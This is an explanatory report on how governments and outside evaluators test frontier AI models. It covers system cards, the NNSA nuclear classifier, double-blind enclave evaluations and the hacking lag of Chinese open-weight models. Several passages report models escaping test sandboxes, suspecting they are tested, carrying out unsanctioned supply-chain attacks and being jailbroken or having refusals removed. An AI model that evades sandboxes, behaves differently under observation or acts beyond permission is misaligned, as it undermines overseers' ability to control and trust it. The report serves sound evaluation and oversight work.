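Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting weaknesses, attract a different group of testers. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) invited researchers to find one prompt that would get ChatGPT Agent to answer all ten of its biological and chemical safety questions. In Anthropic's experience, bounties produce many varied reports, while specialist teams find the subtle problems. Hours of testing are therefore a poor way to compare these efforts. OpenAI reported more than 5,000 hours across three campaigns on its biological safeguards, but an hour with access to the monitor's reasoning is probably worth many without it.

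Outside biosecurity specialists broadly approved of the company's approach. *Risky Business*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, listed the detailed system card and extensive outside red-teaming among practices that other developers could copy, but left open whether the safeguards would prevent misuse.

Government findings changed the safeguards that both companies shipped, but neither company's September account mentions a postponed launch.

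### How system cards report government tests

In its card for ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI describes the government tests in one paragraph and calls UK AISI's work "thorough and instructive". Such cards have become important enough that outsiders now study them. The Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared a 2026 Anthropic card with earlier ones and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* covers how transparent the cards are and how far others can verify them, and the centre did not test the models.

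Government tests still take up little space in some of the 2026 cards. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 covers UK AISI's test of the hacking safeguards under its own heading, in less than a page.

Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 reports UK AISI's results on a cyber range, a simulated computer network in which a model attempts a long attack, alongside five of Anthropic's own hacking evaluations. The summary draws a single conclusion from all the testing, that Opus 5 is better at hacking than Opus 4.8 and worse than Mythos 5, particularly at exploiting the flaws it finds. It doesn't specify how much UK AISI's results contributed to that conclusion.

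A British government spokesperson said that UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release in September 2026. OpenAI's overview of the safety results described Astra as "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios", based on how it handled difficult requests compared with GPT-5.6 Sol. UK AISI published its own new evaluation on 28 September, 25 days after the system card appeared and too late to affect the launch. In simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which plant malicious code in software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Both findings can be true, because OpenAI measured how the model responds to harmful requests and UK AISI measured what it does without permission.

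Apollo Research, a private evaluator that tests models for deception, also examined Astra and found signs that the model was aware of being tested in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting, according to the news site Forkast. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI expanded its account of the limits of its alignment tests, according to the card's change log. It added that seeing no failures in these tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. The revision made the card more cautious, but it also shows that the developer controls the wording even after release.

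Anthropic released its newest Claude models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model, and that Fable has stronger safeguards so that anyone can use it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that UK AISI and two private evaluators, Frontier Design and METR, tested the model before release. Anthropic ran its own test of more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a sealed environment for running a model. The model could solve most of the scenarios only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Both new models also said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected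 they were in a test, and Anthropic concedes that this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict. The same problem affects government and private tests.

The 5.2 card presents METR's findings in the first person, so METR presumably chose the wording. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's conclusion that the model is a "substantial step above Fable 5.1" on tasks with checkable answers and is unlikely to be able to fully automate Anthropic's AI research. METR based this conclusion partly on results that Anthropic reported to it. METR also tested an earlier version that was stronger at AI research than the released one, and thezvi suspected that METR had not been able to run many tests.

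The developer still decides what such findings mean. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace of its AI research, and the company judged that using the model had not met it. A few days earlier, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and perhaps as much as 3, though this was for a newer internal model. thezvi thought that estimate was too close to two for Anthropic to be confident. The day after the release, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build.

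Anthropic also rates the severity of what outside testers find. In its card for the previous version, Mythos 5.1, it reported that an outside partner had seen the model exploit a weakness in a sandbox to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity.

The partner was probably not UK AISI, because Anthropic had reportedly declined to give the institute Mythos 5.1 before the model's launch on 1 September 2026. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the *Financial Times*, says that similar American organisations did get access, and that this was the first time Anthropic had left UK AISI out of pre-release testing. British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American companies. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions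 in about 30% of Anthropic's own simulation runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5. Ten weeks later, UK AISI was again among the testers for Mythos 5.2.

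## Nuclear-weapons tests and the exchange of classified knowledge

When UK AISI tried to bypass OpenAI's biological safeguards in 2025, OpenAI supplied the harmful questions. No company can properly supply such questions for nuclear weapons, because the people who know which answers would help someone build a bomb work for governments and cannot legally share that knowledge with the company.

In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 makes information about designing and building nuclear weapons secret from the moment it exists, whoever works it out. The legal term is Restricted Data. Much of it is held by the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, and its laboratories. If an engineer at an AI company asked a model for part of a weapon design and got a convincing answer, they would have no lawful way to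 look up whether it was right.

Telling the company which of its model's answers are correct would also leak classified information. Suppose a model gives three different figures for the same weapon part in three conversations. The company's staff cannot tell whether any of them is right, but an NNSA specialist can. If the specialist tells them the second figure is correct, they have learned a secret. Marking each answer right or wrong does the same damage if the company has the transcript. A total score over many questions reveals much less.

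Companies can still test models on unclassified nuclear information. In late 2024, OpenAI had nine specialists in radiological and nuclear topics question a version of its o1 model that had not been trained to refuse requests. It also wrote tests using unclassified but potentially sensitive information. Such tests can show how well a model knows the open literature, but not whether it has correctly worked out what that literature omits.

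### Claude in a top-secret environment

In April 2024, NNSA staff began red teaming Claude 3 Sonnet, looking for ways to make it help with nuclear or radiological weapons. Anthropic believes this was the first use of a frontier model in a top-secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). The company prepared Claude for government use through its existing partnership with the cloud provider Amazon Web Services. In October 2024, President Biden called on the Energy Department and other agencies to run AI safety tests in classified settings.

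The pilot later moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and was due to run until February 2025. CAISI and UK AISI tested an upgraded version of that model the same autumn, but their published results did not cover nuclear weapons.

Anthropic did not disclose what NNSA found, because the testing was sensitive. The company told Axios that it planned to share its findings with scientific laboratories and other organisations so that they could run their own tests. The public still has no figures for the number of testers, the number of questions or Claude's performance.

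### A list that NNSA could share

A secret finding is of little use to a developer that has to fix its product. In August 2025, Anthropic described how it and NNSA had got round this after a year of testing:

1. NNSA staff used what they had learned to draw up a list of risk indicators, meaning signs that separate a worrying conversation about developing nuclear weapons from a harmless one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. They wrote it at a classification level that allowed them to give it to Anthropic.
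2. Anthropic's staff turned the list into a classifier that could spot worrying questions as users asked them.
3. Anthropic took example prompts from NNSA and generated hundreds more, some worrying and some harmless.
4. It ran these through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, whose staff checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly.
5. Anthropic refined the classifier in response, and the two sides repeated the cycle.

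The list could leave the secure environment because an expert can describe a suspicious question without giving the answer. As an invented example, an expert could explain how a student asking how a reactor makes electricity differs from someone asking how to take material out of a reactor without inspectors noticing, and the explanation would reveal nothing about weapon design. The real list is not public.

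The prompts had to be artificial because NNSA could not show Anthropic its classified tests, and Anthropic did not want to show NNSA its users' conversations. A company spokesperson gave user privacy as the reason, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, which reports that there were more than 300 prompts. Anthropic wrote that bridging this gap between a security agency and a private company was harder than the technical work.

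### How good the classifier is

On the artificial prompts, the classifier caught 94.8% of the questions about nuclear weapons and raised no false alarms. It labelled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly. Anthropic did not publish how many prompts were worrying and how many harmless, but its percentages imply an answer. With no false alarms, every mistake must be a missed weapons question, so

share of prompts labelled wrongly = share of worrying prompts × share of those missed

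0.038 = p × 0.052, which gives p ≈ 0.73

If there were 300 prompts, about 220 were worrying, and the classifier missed 11 or so of them. The other 80 were harmless.

Eighty harmless conversations are a small sample for measuring false alarms. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations would still get all 80 right about 45% of the time (0.99⁸⁰ ≈ 0.45). That error rate would matter a lot in practice, because very few people who talk to a chatbot about nuclear topics are trying to build a bomb. If 10 conversations in 10,000 were dangerous, the classifier would flag nine or ten of them along with about 100 harmless ones.

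Anthropic saw false alarms when it tried the classifier on real conversations. It started with a limited share of Claude's traffic, as Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) also reported. People were discussing nuclear weapons at the time because of news from the Middle East, and the classifier flagged some of these conversations. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, had enough context to recognise them as talk about current events. Anthropic did not publish a false-alarm rate for real traffic.

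The detection rate is harder to check. Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know about the classifier, sent Claude deliberately worrying prompts during routine work, and the classifier caught them. This is encouraging, but nobody reviews the unflagged conversations to count what the classifier missed. Anthropic built the classifier from NNSA's list and measured the 94.8% rate on prompts it generated from NNSA's examples, so the figure mostly reflects how well the classifier learned what NNSA had already thought of. Anthropic also conceded that the artificial prompts were clearly benign or clearly worrying, while real conversations often fall in between. A careful criminal would aim for that middle ground by splitting up a question or inventing a cover story, and Anthropic published no results for disguised prompts.

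Even so, the classifier is probably better than one Anthropic could have built alone, because people with classified knowledge chose the warning signs and checked the labels. Anthropic planned to share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could work with NNSA in the same way.

### The 2026 dispute

A dispute unrelated to nuclear testing soon threatened the partnership. Early in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, with six months to phase it out. An NNSA spokesperson said the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology, according to *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026). The statement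 did not mention the nuclear testing.

On 27 August a federal judge in California sided with Anthropic against the broader restrictions, but on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's separate designation of the company as a supply-chain risk, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. NNSA is part of the Energy Department, so the California ruling seems to matter more for it. But classified tests like these run a company's model on government systems, so an order to stop using the company's products could easily end the testing too.

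### The TRAINS Taskforce

NNSA worked with Anthropic directly. In November 2024, the government also set up a body to bring its specialists together for CAISI's tests. It is called the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, and CAISI chairs it. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the first members:

- the Defense Department, including its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office and the NSA
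- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories
- the Department of Homeland Security, including the agency that protects civilian networks
- the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency

By May 2026, people from more than ten agencies were taking part. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory was one of the first ten laboratories to join (PNNL, 2024).

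The members are supposed to contribute experts, equipment and money, develop new tests together, and carry out joint risk assessments and red teaming. Their remit covers nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, hacking, critical infrastructure and conventional military uses. The division of labour makes sense because CAISI's staff know how to run a model and get the best performance out of it, while the laboratories know whether its answers about weapons are correct. CAISI leads only unclassified evaluations, so it depends on the Energy Department for nuclear questions. The NSA now has its own classified hacking benchmark under a 2026 executive order.

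NIST has not published a list of the tests that TRAINS members took part in. The nearest public example is the 2024 test of o1, which several of these agencies advised on.

### What a classified test requires

CAISI's May 2026 agreements allow testing in "classified environments". In practice, this requires people with security clearances, a secure place to work, and a way to run the model there.

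Company employees who help to run the model also need clearances, and some developers employ people who have them. When OpenAI agreed in early 2025 to supply its models to the US national laboratories, it said that researchers with clearances would review uses connected with nuclear security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety*. But few people understand both weapons policy and language models. After a week in the Bay Area with professionals on an AI and nuclear policy programme, Murphy wrote in *Two Black Boxes* that the two fields urgently need to learn more about each other.

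The work also has to happen on computers that the government has approved for the secrets in question. These are normally cut off from the public internet, so to test an agent that uses the web, testers would have to supply substitutes for the sites it needs.

The testers can then get access to the model in two ways. The developer can put a copy on the government's machines, which gives the testers the most control but puts the company's most valuable property on someone else's computers. Alternatively, the testers can use a protected connection to a copy that the developer or a cloud company runs in an approved data centre. Their questions then go to machines run by outsiders, so the machines and their operators need approval too. Either way, the test records are likely to be classified, so the developer may not get the transcripts that would help it most.

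Approved computers of the right size used to be scarce, but they are becoming less so. By August 2025, OpenAI's o-series models were running on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory that had moved to a classified network earlier that year, according to NNSA (2025). In June 2026 the agency opened a cloud service with Amazon Web Services that links its laboratories and factories. It was the first cloud with agency-wide approval for Secret/Restricted Data, according to NNSA (2026). Both systems are meant for research and weapons work. NNSA didn't mention testing the safety of models in either announcement, but a laboratory could presumably use the same systems for that.

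Approval takes time, however. About seven months passed between OpenAI's announcement about Venado and NNSA's confirmation that the models were running there. A developer can release several models in that time, so a classified test that needs a new installation for each model will often be late.

### Tests in which neither side sees the other's secrets

Software might reduce the need for trust. On 27 March 2026, CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that writes open-source software for computing on data that the owner will not hand over. NIST's *Announcement* (2026) lists intellectual property, data protection and national security as reasons why a model or a set of test questions might have to stay confidential. CAISI hopes to use the results in voluntary standards, including standards for measuring how AI affects productivity at work, so protecting nuclear secrets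 is only one possible use. The announcement included no results, but OpenMined's software, PySyft, had already been through one trial and has since been through two more.

PySyft relies on a secure enclave, a computer chip that encrypts everything it holds in memory so that even the owner of the computer cannot read it. The manufacturer burns a secret number into each chip. The chip uses it to sign a digital fingerprint of the software it is running, and anyone can compare that fingerprint with the program they expect. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe a test that works roughly as follows:

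1. One side starts an enclave on a cloud computer. It can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
2. Both sides check the signed fingerprint.
3. If necessary, each side uploads a fake version of its model or questions, so that the other can write code that fits.
4. The developer uploads the real model and the tester uploads the real questions. Each can black out parts of its code, and the software checks that the hidden parts use only approved functions that cannot send data out.
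5. Both sides approve the code. The enclave runs the test and releases the result to whomever they have agreed on.

In the first trial, in 2024, staff from UK AISI and Anthropic used no secret material. They ran GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, on five rows of a public biology dataset. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. The computers needed 1 minute and 11 seconds, and the participants spent the rest agreeing on what to run.

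In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced tests with real secrets. AVERI, an independent evaluation institute, ran previously unused prompts from the benchmark group MLCommons on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The prompts covered chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, hacking, hate speech and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran its own prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither tester could see the model's parameters, and Google could not see the prompts or the responses. CAISI was not involved.

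The pilot had some weak points. AVERI accepted that it could not inspect all of Google's code, because rewriting it in open-source parts was too much work for the project. The method also assumes that the cloud company and the chip manufacturer will not conspire against the people using the enclave. In this pilot, Google owned the model, rented out the computer and ran the service that verified the enclave, so AVERI was trusting the company it wanted to hide its questions from. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that using Google's verification service increased the trust placed in Google. The pilot also ran on a single chip, while the largest models need many chips working together.

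Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) argue in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Google DeepMind's post about the pilot, that the method matters most for sensitive evaluations such as those by governments. It would make it easier for a government to test a model without revealing its questions. But encryption does not make a commercial cloud an approved place for Restricted Data, and NNSA would still need lawyers and security officers to agree. An enclave also would not help with the harder half of the problem, telling a developer enough about a dangerous answer to prevent it. NNSA's list of indicators did help with that.

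A simpler approach is for the tester to hold both the model and the test data. In August 2026, NIST started a programme that tests models on hidden datasets in a closed environment, beginning with image analysis, according to Bordoloi's *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (2026). This works easily for open-weight models, which anyone can download, but the developer of a closed model has to trust the tester with the model.

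### The argument over secret results

Outsiders have to take the tester's word for classified tests. Nobody outside the project can tell how well Claude did in NNSA's tests, or whether the tests were any good. Readers of the published 2024 reports could at least spot Claude's shifting scores and the discrepancy in one of o1's scores. Similar faults in a classified report could go unnoticed for years. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by Canada's industry ministry (ISED) for the international testing network, calls high-quality reporting a prerequisite for meaningful oversight.

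Governments also have interests that could bias their tests. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, so the US government buys from the companies it tests. An agency might judge a model too leniently if it wants to use it, or too harshly if it is in a dispute with the company. Publishing the test gives outsiders some chance of noticing such bias.

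Defenders of secrecy argue that publishing a nuclear test would do the harm it is meant to prevent, because the questions and correct answers would form a partial weapons manual. A hostile group could use even a list of scores to choose which model to ask. Secrecy also keeps test questions out of training data. A 2024 study by Xu and others, cited by Trask and colleagues, found strong evidence of leaked test questions in about half of 31 models.

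This reply is convincing for questions, transcripts and marks on individual answers, but much weaker for the date of a test, the version of the model, the number of questions, or whether the company changed anything afterwards. Anthropic published such figures for its classifier, apparently without harm. Detailed checking could also happen in secret. For example, a second national laboratory could repeat the first one's tests, and the government could publish only whether the results agreed.

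In 2026, the US government has kept more about its AI safety work secret than the danger of spreading weapons knowledge can explain. In August, the White House was working with companies on safety measures that it kept secret, while lawmakers criticised its strategy as "ad-hoc" (Tucker, 2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*). *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the NSA took a key role in a new voluntary testing programme that month. The agency's deputy director did not say which companies had joined, although their names would not help anyone build a weapon. Protecting an unreleased product is a separate and often fair reason for secrecy, and the EU AI Act has confidentiality rules for it, but that reason usually no longer applies once the product goes on sale.

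## Tests of Chinese open-weight models without the developer's help

The tests of Claude, o1 and ChatGPT Agent all depended on the developers' cooperation. Testers don't need that cooperation for an open-weight model, because anyone can download its trained parameters and run them. Most of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai.

For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the model from the sharing site Hugging Face, ran it on its own cloud servers and sent nothing to Z.ai. The company therefore could not record the questions, limit the testing time or object to publication. But CAISI had to choose the hardware and settings itself, and a bad choice can make a model look weaker than it is. To guard against this, it first reproduced two results that Z.ai had published.

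The testers usually receive the model when everyone else does, so they cannot get faults fixed before release.

### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek in 2025

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results. On 30 September, CAISI reported on DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 (an update of R1) and V3.1. It compared them with the American models GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss from OpenAI and Opus 4 from Anthropic. The 19 benchmarks included public ones and private ones that CAISI had built with universities and other agencies.

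The best American model beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark, with the largest gaps in hacking and software engineering. That December, CAISI reprinted many of the scores when it evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved on five of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 |
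| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 |

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick summarized the results by saying that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". That fairly describes the hacking scores, but V3.1 narrowly beat Opus 4 in science and clearly beat it in mathematics. V3.1 also beat gpt-oss, the only other downloadable model in the table, on three of the five benchmarks.

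CAISI also looked at cost, security, censorship and adoption. One American model did similar work to DeepSeek's for 35% less on average. By April 2026, however, DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely to be hijacked as agents built on the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

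For a downloadable model, the hijacking result matters more than the jailbreak result. A criminal who has the parameters has little need for a jailbreak because they can remove the model's refusals, while a business that installs the model wants its agent to resist hijacking and so has every reason to keep whatever resistance the model has.

### Can a government judge a rival's products?

Lutnick called the evaluation a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and described reliance on foreign AI as "dangerous and shortsighted". In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford called it a "political hit piece". He argued that the government was using fear to protect corporate power and had no evidence of backdoors, spyware or stolen data. MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* (2025) pointed out that the comparison left out xAI's Grok, an American model known to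 have produced misinformation and hateful language.

The complaint about the framing is fair, because CAISI's duties include defending American AI interests abroad and its minister presented the results like a sales pitch. Hartford is also right that CAISI announced no backdoor. Ticong (2025) reported in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that CAISI tested downloaded copies, so it could not have seen how DeepSeek's own service handles users' data.

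The measurements are better supported. Anyone can download the same models and repeat the public benchmarks, and CAISI has published results favorable to Chinese companies. In July 2026 it found that none of 31 public hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2, and that the model refused most openly malicious hacking requests even when testers used public jailbreaks. UK AISI tested GLM-5.2's hacking ability with different tasks and reached the same estimate as CAISI.

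### How to measure a lag in months

That estimate is in months, now the usual way to describe the gap between open and closed models, or between Chinese and American ones. The size of the gap matters politically. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their lead over China allows. Qian quotes this argument in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer.

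CAISI (2026) explained its method in an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it placed about eight months behind the American frontier:

1. CAISI runs many models on the same tasks, with the same software and spending limits.
2. It estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task, so that the chance of success is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ)). This comes from item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who have sat different questions.
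3. It plots each model's ability against its release date and draws a trend line through the American models that set a new record, and another through the Chinese ones.
4. The horizontal distance between the lines is the lag. As a check, testers can look for the older American model that scores about the same and count the months between the two releases.

V4 Pro scored 800 on CAISI's scale, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. A model 400 points ahead of another has ten times the odds of solving a task. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

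The result depends heavily on the choice of tasks. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier. DeepSeek itself estimated a lag of three to six months in its technical paper, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. CAISI chose its tests before seeing any results and included some that DeepSeek could not have trained on. V4 Pro scored 44% on a private software test, compared with 60% for Opus 4.6, but was slightly ahead on three public mathematics tests. Leaked questions could explain part of that pattern, and so could the private test being harder, since nearly every model scores above 90% on the mathematics tests.

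A single ability score also does not show differences between fields. CAISI gave equal weight to hacking, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and a different weighting would change the number of months.

### UK AISI's comparison of open and closed models

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, covers only hacking. The institute looked directly for the closed model that each open model matched, without using a trend line. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. A technically minded novice could manage the easiest 18, while the hardest 8 call for a specialist with more than ten years' experience.

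GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On a cyber range, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older than GLM-5.2. V4-Pro did worse on the range than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading hacking model even when new. UK AISI gave the range results less weight because it has few ranges and because a model with the necessary hacking skill may still stall through poor long-term planning.

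Together these results gave a lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The claim that the gap has narrowed is weaker than the new estimate, because it rests on two models and the older figures come from internal tests that UK AISI did not publish. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had earlier given a range of four to eight months, using outside data on general performance. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, read CAISI's chart for V4 Pro as showing that the gap was growing.

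Much of this disagreement goes away when the testers measure the same thing:

| Model | Tester | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Five fields | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | Short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | All fields | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Hacking | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
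| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Cyber range | Just under 7 months |

A lag in months is also a poor measure of how much weaker a model is. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had seen. GLM-5.2 came out two months later and matched models from February, so its lag was only four months. Yet on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21% and Mythos Preview at 57%. UK AISI warned that its result could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat April's jump.

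The lag matters to the institute because it is the time defenders have before anyone can use a similar ability without safeguards. The institute also found the open models cheaper, with a full run on the range costing $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with either Opus model.

### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish its parameters by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) seven days after the release. The institutes must have tested a hosted version, since nobody could download the model yet. They said they could run only some of their tests because of the way Moonshot hosted it.

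They used two tests, ExploitBench and a cyber range called The Last Ones. ExploitBench, which Carnegie Mellon University developed, has 41 tasks, each based on a real flaw in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. A model earns partial credit for each step towards a complete attack. The Last Ones simulates a company network of about 20 computers. The attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

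| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Tasks ending in full control of the program | 0 of 41 | Not given | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached on the range | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

*China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives the American average on ExploitBench and notes that the institutes did not name the models behind it. Without the names, these scores cannot be converted into a gap in months, and the institutes did not try. GLM-5.2's score also differs from the 21% in CAISI's report earlier that month by about three times the standard error. Kimi K3's lead over GLM-5.2 is larger than that difference, and Kimi K3 was ahead on both tests.

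Kimi K3 was clearly weaker than the American models, but it completed the range in one of ten attempts. The most capable closed models had completed it in six or seven out of ten. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own if somebody directed it to and gave it a way in.

The institutes called the results preliminary. Their estimate of K3's overall hacking ability was less certain than for other models because it came from ExploitBench alone. The range had no defenders, did not penalise actions that would set off an alarm, and contained a route its designers had put there on purpose. The institutes had also switched off the classifiers on the American models to measure their full ability. The public gets those models with the classifiers on, whereas K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. The gap between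 K3 and the American models is therefore probably smaller for a criminal than it appears in the table.

Moonshot later published the parameters, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

### Safeguards that anyone can remove

Capability scores for downloaded models are also minimum estimates, even though no developer restricts the testing. CAISI left GLM-5.2's trained refusals in place. UK AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so it thought its scores were slightly low.

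Governments learn even less from tests of refusals, because users can remove a model's refusals by editing its parameters, a technique known as "abliteration". The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) put the cost of doing this to one Chinese model at a few thousand dollars of computing. For this reason, CAISI described its safeguards scores for GLM-5.2 as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. Even with its refusals intact, GLM-5.2 refused none of ten ExploitBench tasks, because building an attack in a benchmark does not look openly malicious.

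Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, made this problem more serious. In August 2026 the company held back the model's parameters for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). That month, US lawmakers began asking why CAISI's reports had stopped. On 17 September CAISI published an assessment that called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking. Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own evaluation on 30 October, which found the model more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026). Any government with enough computing power can check another's results in this way, which it cannot do with an unreleased closed model.

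Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, also tested GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, used simple techniques to get past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. According to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, it produced complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. That would put it level with a closed model from four months earlier. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used an index of several hacking benchmarks and estimated a lag of six to seven months. Whether the House committee is right that Chinese models are no longer "safely six months behind" in hacking therefore depends on the measure used.

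In December 2026, UK AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into a hardened simulated network in every completed run, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6 Astra came out in September, so if Barry's lag holds, a downloadable model would reach that level in March or April 2027. Chip controls and tighter protection of American models against copying could stretch the lag to nine months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

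Ordinary benchmarks are also poorly suited to finding hidden behaviour. A model trained to write insecure code only when the prompt contains a rare phrase would pass all of them unless a tester used that phrase. Researchers who have the parameters can examine the model's internal workings, but none of these evaluations reported a way to rule out such a trigger.

Developers of open-weight models can still choose what to teach them. Moonshot removed hacking material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to The Straits Times' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The model scored 81.0% on the company's own hacking benchmark, against 90.5% for a version trained with that material, and it still beat its predecessor. A user would have to retrain the model to restore the missing skill, which is harder than removing a refusal, but anyone who downloads the model can use the skill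 that remains.

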